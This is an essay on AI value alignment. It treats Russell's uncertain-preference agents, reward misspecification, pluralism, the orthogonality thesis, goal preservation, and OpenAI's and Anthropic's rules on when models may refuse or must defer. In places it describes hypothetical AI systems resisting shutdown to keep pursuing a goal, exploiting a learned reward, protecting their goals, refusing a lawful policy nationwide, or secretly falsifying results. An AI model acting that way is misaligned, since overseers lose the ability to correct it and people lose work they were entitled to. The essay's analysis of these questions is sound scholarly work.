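The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks most AI research has followed a dangerous model, in which people write down an objective and a machine pursues it as effectively as it can. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes his warning that people may give machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and found that his food did too. A more capable machine makes the problem worse. A robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could not fetch the coffee once it was off.

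Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise a similar worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer has preferences between outcomes, and an AI system maximises a score that only approximates them. An incompetent system is fairly safe. An untrained robot, for example, will probably just fall over. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with almost any fixed score for outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. The result also covers scores learned from people's choices, so learning a goal once and then fixing it does not remove the danger, although limiting the system's abilities by the right amount does.

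Russell's remedy is a machine whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, but which is initially unsure what they are and treats people's behaviour as evidence of them. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose a benefit office's software has drafted letters stopping some families' payments, and estimates a 60% chance that the official in charge wants to send them. Sending them is worth 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't, and holding them back is worth 0. If the software sends the letters without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it asks first, it sends them only when she wants them sent, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. For the same reason, it should let her switch it off. The advantage disappears if the software is certain of her wishes, and shrinks if she is a poor judge of them.

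Checking what the user wants would have helped Midas, who didn't want golden food, but it does not help when an official wants to stop rightful payments. The software would ask, she would say yes, and it would serve her better than any cruder system. Russell wants machines to take account of everyone's preferences, including those of the families owed the payments. But someone would still have to decide how much each person's wishes count.

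### Giving a system values and choosing them

Gabriel and Ghazavi divide this problem into two tasks. The technical task is to make a system follow a set of values reliably. The normative task is to choose the values, and to settle who has the right to choose them when people disagree. They quote Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A system that met Wiener's condition would be a technical success, but its purpose could still be unjustified, because people have desired some terrible things.

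Gabriel and Ghazavi also ask what designers should do if a whole society's values are wrong. A system that learned its values from the citizens of ancient Athens would have learned to treat slavery as acceptable, and more data from the same citizens would have increased its confidence in that judgment. As part of an answer, they mention the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who studies which institutions and social practices outside the system make such errors less likely.

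What people want is still relevant to whether a goal is worthwhile. A council that learns nobody wants its new service has a good reason to drop it. But a preference is one reason among others, and the strength of a preference does not show that it outweighs the rest.

### Mistaking a means for an end

Even one person's goals are hard to learn, because people choose many things for the sake of something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine that Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

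They show how much harm this confusion can do with an example that has only three situations. An agent earns nothing while it waits for a chance to take a step that earns −1. After that step, it can either move on to a prize and then return to waiting, or stay where it is and earn −1 every turn. If the prize is worth 100 and the average wait is 98 turns, a full round takes 100 turns and earns 99.

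The person values the step only because it leads to the prize, and would otherwise avoid it. But an agent learning from her choices might conclude that the step is good in itself and give it a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the prize.

| | Average per turn by the person's real goals | Average per turn by the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going for the prize | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Stay at the costly step | −1 | 5 |

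The agent maximises the learned reward by staying at the costly step for ever, which is the worst thing it could do for the person's own goals.

This mistake is easy to make because people compare options partly by what they expect to happen later, while a common method of learning from their choices assumes they compare only what happens during the options themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the data consist of choices between single steps, this method can treat the whole future value of a situation as an immediate reward. They prove the disastrous result only for their small example, but expect similar trouble wherever prizes are rare and the steps towards them are easy to repeat.

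Benefit inspectors open investigations in the hope of correcting payments, but software that learned from their choices might treat an open investigation as good in itself. Better methods could separate the inspectors' ends from their means, but the benefits office would still have to ask whether those ends were justified.

### Values to suit every community

People also differ in what they ultimately want. Supporters of pluralistic alignment therefore hope to build AI systems that reflect many sets of values instead of one. *Slurry-as-a-Service*, the sequel to the 2019 mulching satire, applies their idea to turning people into food. Its fictional company, ValueMulch, sells software that selects victims according to local values. Customers can choose a template such as "Dignity-First Mulching" or upload their own moral code.

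The company tests its software on 32 communities. It works out what share of each group a community wants mulched, then measures how far the software departs from that share. The error for women is 0.02 in one community and 0.04 in another, and the error for dissidents is zero in one community. When people complain about the selections, the company discards their answers and generates new ones. One satisfied resident says that residents at least "get a say in how the AI decides to kill."

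In a note to readers, the satirists explain that they object to treating the choice of values as a technical problem, because a system can solve that problem and still do great harm. They do not think all alignment work is evil.

Pluralists have a fair reply. A company that built a single moral outlook into a product with a billion users would be imposing it on most of them, and many differences between communities are harmless. People can reasonably disagree about how frank a doctor should be with a dying patient, for example. ValueMulch would even have to spare everyone in a community that rejected mulching, a prospect that alarms its owners. A pluralist could also refuse to let a community's preferences decide whether one of its members lives. But she could not get that limit from ValueMulch's surveys, which record how many people each community wants to kill. (A community may not even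 have a consistent preference to match, as Arrow's theorem shows for voting.)

### Recording why people value things

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) defend a pluralist approach that would bring AI systems and the institutions around them into line with what people value at the same time, without imposing one idea of a good life. They point out that a system can do exactly what its owners intend and still harm people if the owners' goals are bad for everyone else. For example, a person joins a social network hoping for meaningful connection, but the software records this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the stock market as quarterly revenue.

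They blame part of the failure on how designers represent values. A list of preferences may record that someone put her career before her family, but not whether she was ambitious or under pressure. Economists have tried to correct for this by ignoring choices people make when addicted or poorly informed. This requires a view about what counts as addiction or enough information, which the preferences do not supply. Written principles can contain more, but they give a language model little guidance on how to apply them to new cases. For example, an automated moderator that follows a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

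Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record the reasons behind people's values and how one value supports another. Such a model could show that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or looks after her health so that she can be there for her children. It would help with Alice's vegetables, and might also distinguish a considered change of mind, such as a society's rejection of slavery, from one caused by manipulation.

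This approach is closer to Richardson's way of reasoning about ends than to counting choices. Edelman and colleagues admit that it is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They compare their models to a grammar because the models limit what can count as a value but leave people free to decide which values to hold. That makes the approach pluralist, but it also means that a model could represent a bad goal, just as people can tell lies in correct English. For example, a thick model could record the values of a minister who thinks that poor people deserve their poverty. If an institution also listened to claimants, it would hear objections to his policy, but someone would still have to judge between them.

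### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, gives a reason not to count on even a highly intelligent machine to see that its goal is bad. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding means to ends, and a machine could use great skill to make as many paperclips as possible.

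The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people wrongly move from this claim to a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance that AI will be hostile. That is a good objection to using the thesis as a forecast, but the possibility alone shows that a system's skill does not guarantee that its goal is good.

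Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reply that the orthogonality thesis is true only of a narrow kind of intelligence. People who fear that AI will destroy humanity usually combine the thesis with the claim that machines will surpass humans in virtually every field. Müller and Cannon argue that such machines ought to surpass humans in ethics too. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking which goals matter as the battle changes. They also imagine a program that plays the board game Go and works out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They see no reason why a program that can reason that far beyond the game could not also think, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

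Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a machine could consider adopting a different goal and reject it. To compare two goals, the machine needs a standard, and the standard it has is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser asked whether it should preserve ecosystems instead would work out which choice led to more paperclips. It might change its goal if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised to keep 10¹⁷ paperclips safe if it agreed, but it would still be making the change for the sake of paperclips.

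A highly intelligent machine could reflect on its goals, as Müller and Cannon say, but it would need some standard to do so, as Häggström points out. His argument works best for a machine with a single overriding goal. A machine with several goals and no fixed ranking could test each against the others, as people do, although the whole set might still be bad. Häggström leaves open whether there are moral truths that hold whatever a machine's goals are. If there are, a very intelligent machine might discover them, but Müller and Cannon acknowledge that it might not be motivated to act on them.

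### Dropping a goal and judging it

Bostrom and others also expect an intelligent machine to protect its final goal, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it has given up. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require it to do so. They call instrumental rationality "means-rationality" and contrast it with "ends-rationality", which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. They argue that a machine that gives up a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because by the time the old goal goes unmet, the machine no longer has that goal.

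A critic on the forum LessWrong adapts an example from *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and not on the second, when she no longer has the goal, so on the paper's account she is never means-irrational. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting something she knows is necessary for it.

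Which side is right depends on Marian's goal. If she wants the wall to be blue, she should press the button. If she wants only to avoid failing at any goal she has at the time, the button doesn't matter, because she won't fail either way. Most goals seem more like the first kind. People who write wills, for example, care about what happens after they die, when they will no longer have any goals.

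In the same discussion, Southan does not use the argument to predict that machines will change their goals, and acknowledges that there may be other reasons to expect them not to. Southan also assumes that the machine is not ends-rational, because people who expect machines to protect their goals usually also accept the orthogonality thesis.

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to expect a machine to replace a bad goal with a good one. Marian can lose her goal without asking whether blue is a good colour for the wall. A machine that could drop the goal of driving claimants away could just as easily drop the goal of paying them. It would have to be ends-rational to have a reason to drop one and keep the other.

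### Intelligence that includes judging goals

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* that researchers could try to build machines that work out which goals are worthwhile. They call the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has the "instrumentality thesis". They think researchers who adopt this view are making a value judgment, since they could instead count the ability to work out which goals are worthwhile as a form of intelligence. A machine with this ability could form its own opinion of the goals people assigned it, and decide whether and how to resist them. Whether people should want such machines or completely obedient ones is also a question of values.

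Changing the definition of intelligence might change what researchers try to build, but it would not give any machine good judgement. Researchers would also need a way to test the result. A tester can measure skill at chess by counting wins, but to measure skill at judging goals she would need to know the right answers already, or at least recognise a good argument for one. Recognising a good argument is more realistic, since people often recognise a good objection that they had not thought of. A machine could therefore be useful as a critic of goals before anyone had grounds to treat it as an authority on them.

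Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not want experts or machines to settle such questions alone. Following Dewey and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they describe democracy as a kind of social intelligence, in which people include everyone affected, try out policies, and use dissent to find their mistakes. On this view, if a machine objected to looking only for overpayments, the objection would contribute to a debate that people still had to settle.

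### What OpenAI and Anthropic let their models refuse

AI companies already have to decide how far their models may question a goal. OpenAI sets out its policy in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Faithfulness is the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

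A model can decline an assigned objective that crosses one of OpenAI's boundaries. OpenAI intended an earlier version of its Model Spec, introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, to cover every reason for refusing a request. The new version also tells models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, which leaves more to their judgement. But *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for models to pursue independently. A model should not abandon a harmless task just because it calculates that another would do more good.

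The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report on the Chinese site 凤凰网, notes that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully follow the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

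Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more openly on the model's own ethical judgement. It contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Beyond these, Claude may refuse a task that it judges sufficiently unethical, even when the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution calls this being a conscientious objector. Claude may explain its disagreement, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, or resist people who want to correct it or shut it down.

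Suppose a benefit office asks a model to find claimants who will abandon a rightful claim. Under OpenAI's document, the model would have to weigh the office's wishes against the claimants' ability to act for themselves and the foreseeable harm to them, while under Anthropic's it would have to judge how wrong the task was. Both documents probably give it grounds to refuse. If the office asked it to look for overpayments and ignore underpayments, neither would give it much reason to refuse, though it could point out the omission.

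OpenAI wrote the limits for its models. At Anthropic, the philosopher Amanda Askell led the writing of the constitution, and earlier Claude models commented on it. Benefit claimants had no vote on either document. That matters little when a company sets the terms of an ordinary product, as an insurer does when it sets premiums within the law. It matters more once public agencies depend on the product, because the company's limits then help determine which policies officials can carry out.

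### Why a model might defer when it disagrees

Both companies want a model to accept correction even when it thinks the people correcting it are wrong. The main argument is that training is imperfect, so a model may have faulty values without anyone noticing. The model's confidence doesn't show that its values are good, because a model with bad values could be just as confident.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that a model's values are sound. If it overrides people, it does good worth 10 when its values are sound and harm worth 1,000 when they are not. The expected result is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −40.5, so people should want it to defer, even though it would usually have been right. If they could be 99.9% sure of its values, the expected result would be about +9, and they would have less reason to insist. The case for deference should therefore weaken as people get better at checking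 a model's values. In the meantime, Anthropic's constitution accepts that Claude should not resist correction even when resisting would be right.

Deference also protects people with bad goals. If the minister has faulty values and the model has sound ones, a model that always obeyed would still act on the minister's. Letting a model refuse but not resist is a compromise between these dangers. If it refuses to look for claimants who will give up, the office is no better able to find them than before. If it secretly falsified the results, it would be making policy itself, and officials could not easily discover or correct its mistakes.

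A model's refusal has a larger effect than a person's. When a clerk refuses an order, her manager can ask another clerk, but if every office uses the same model, its refusal may stop a policy nationwide. The company that wrote the model's limits has then in effect overruled the minister. Few people would mind if the policy was to drive away rightful claimants, but if it was a lawful search for overpayments that the model merely judged unwise, the voters who supported it would have a fair complaint. If the model never refused, however, an office with a cruel policy would no longer need to find clerks willing to carry it out.
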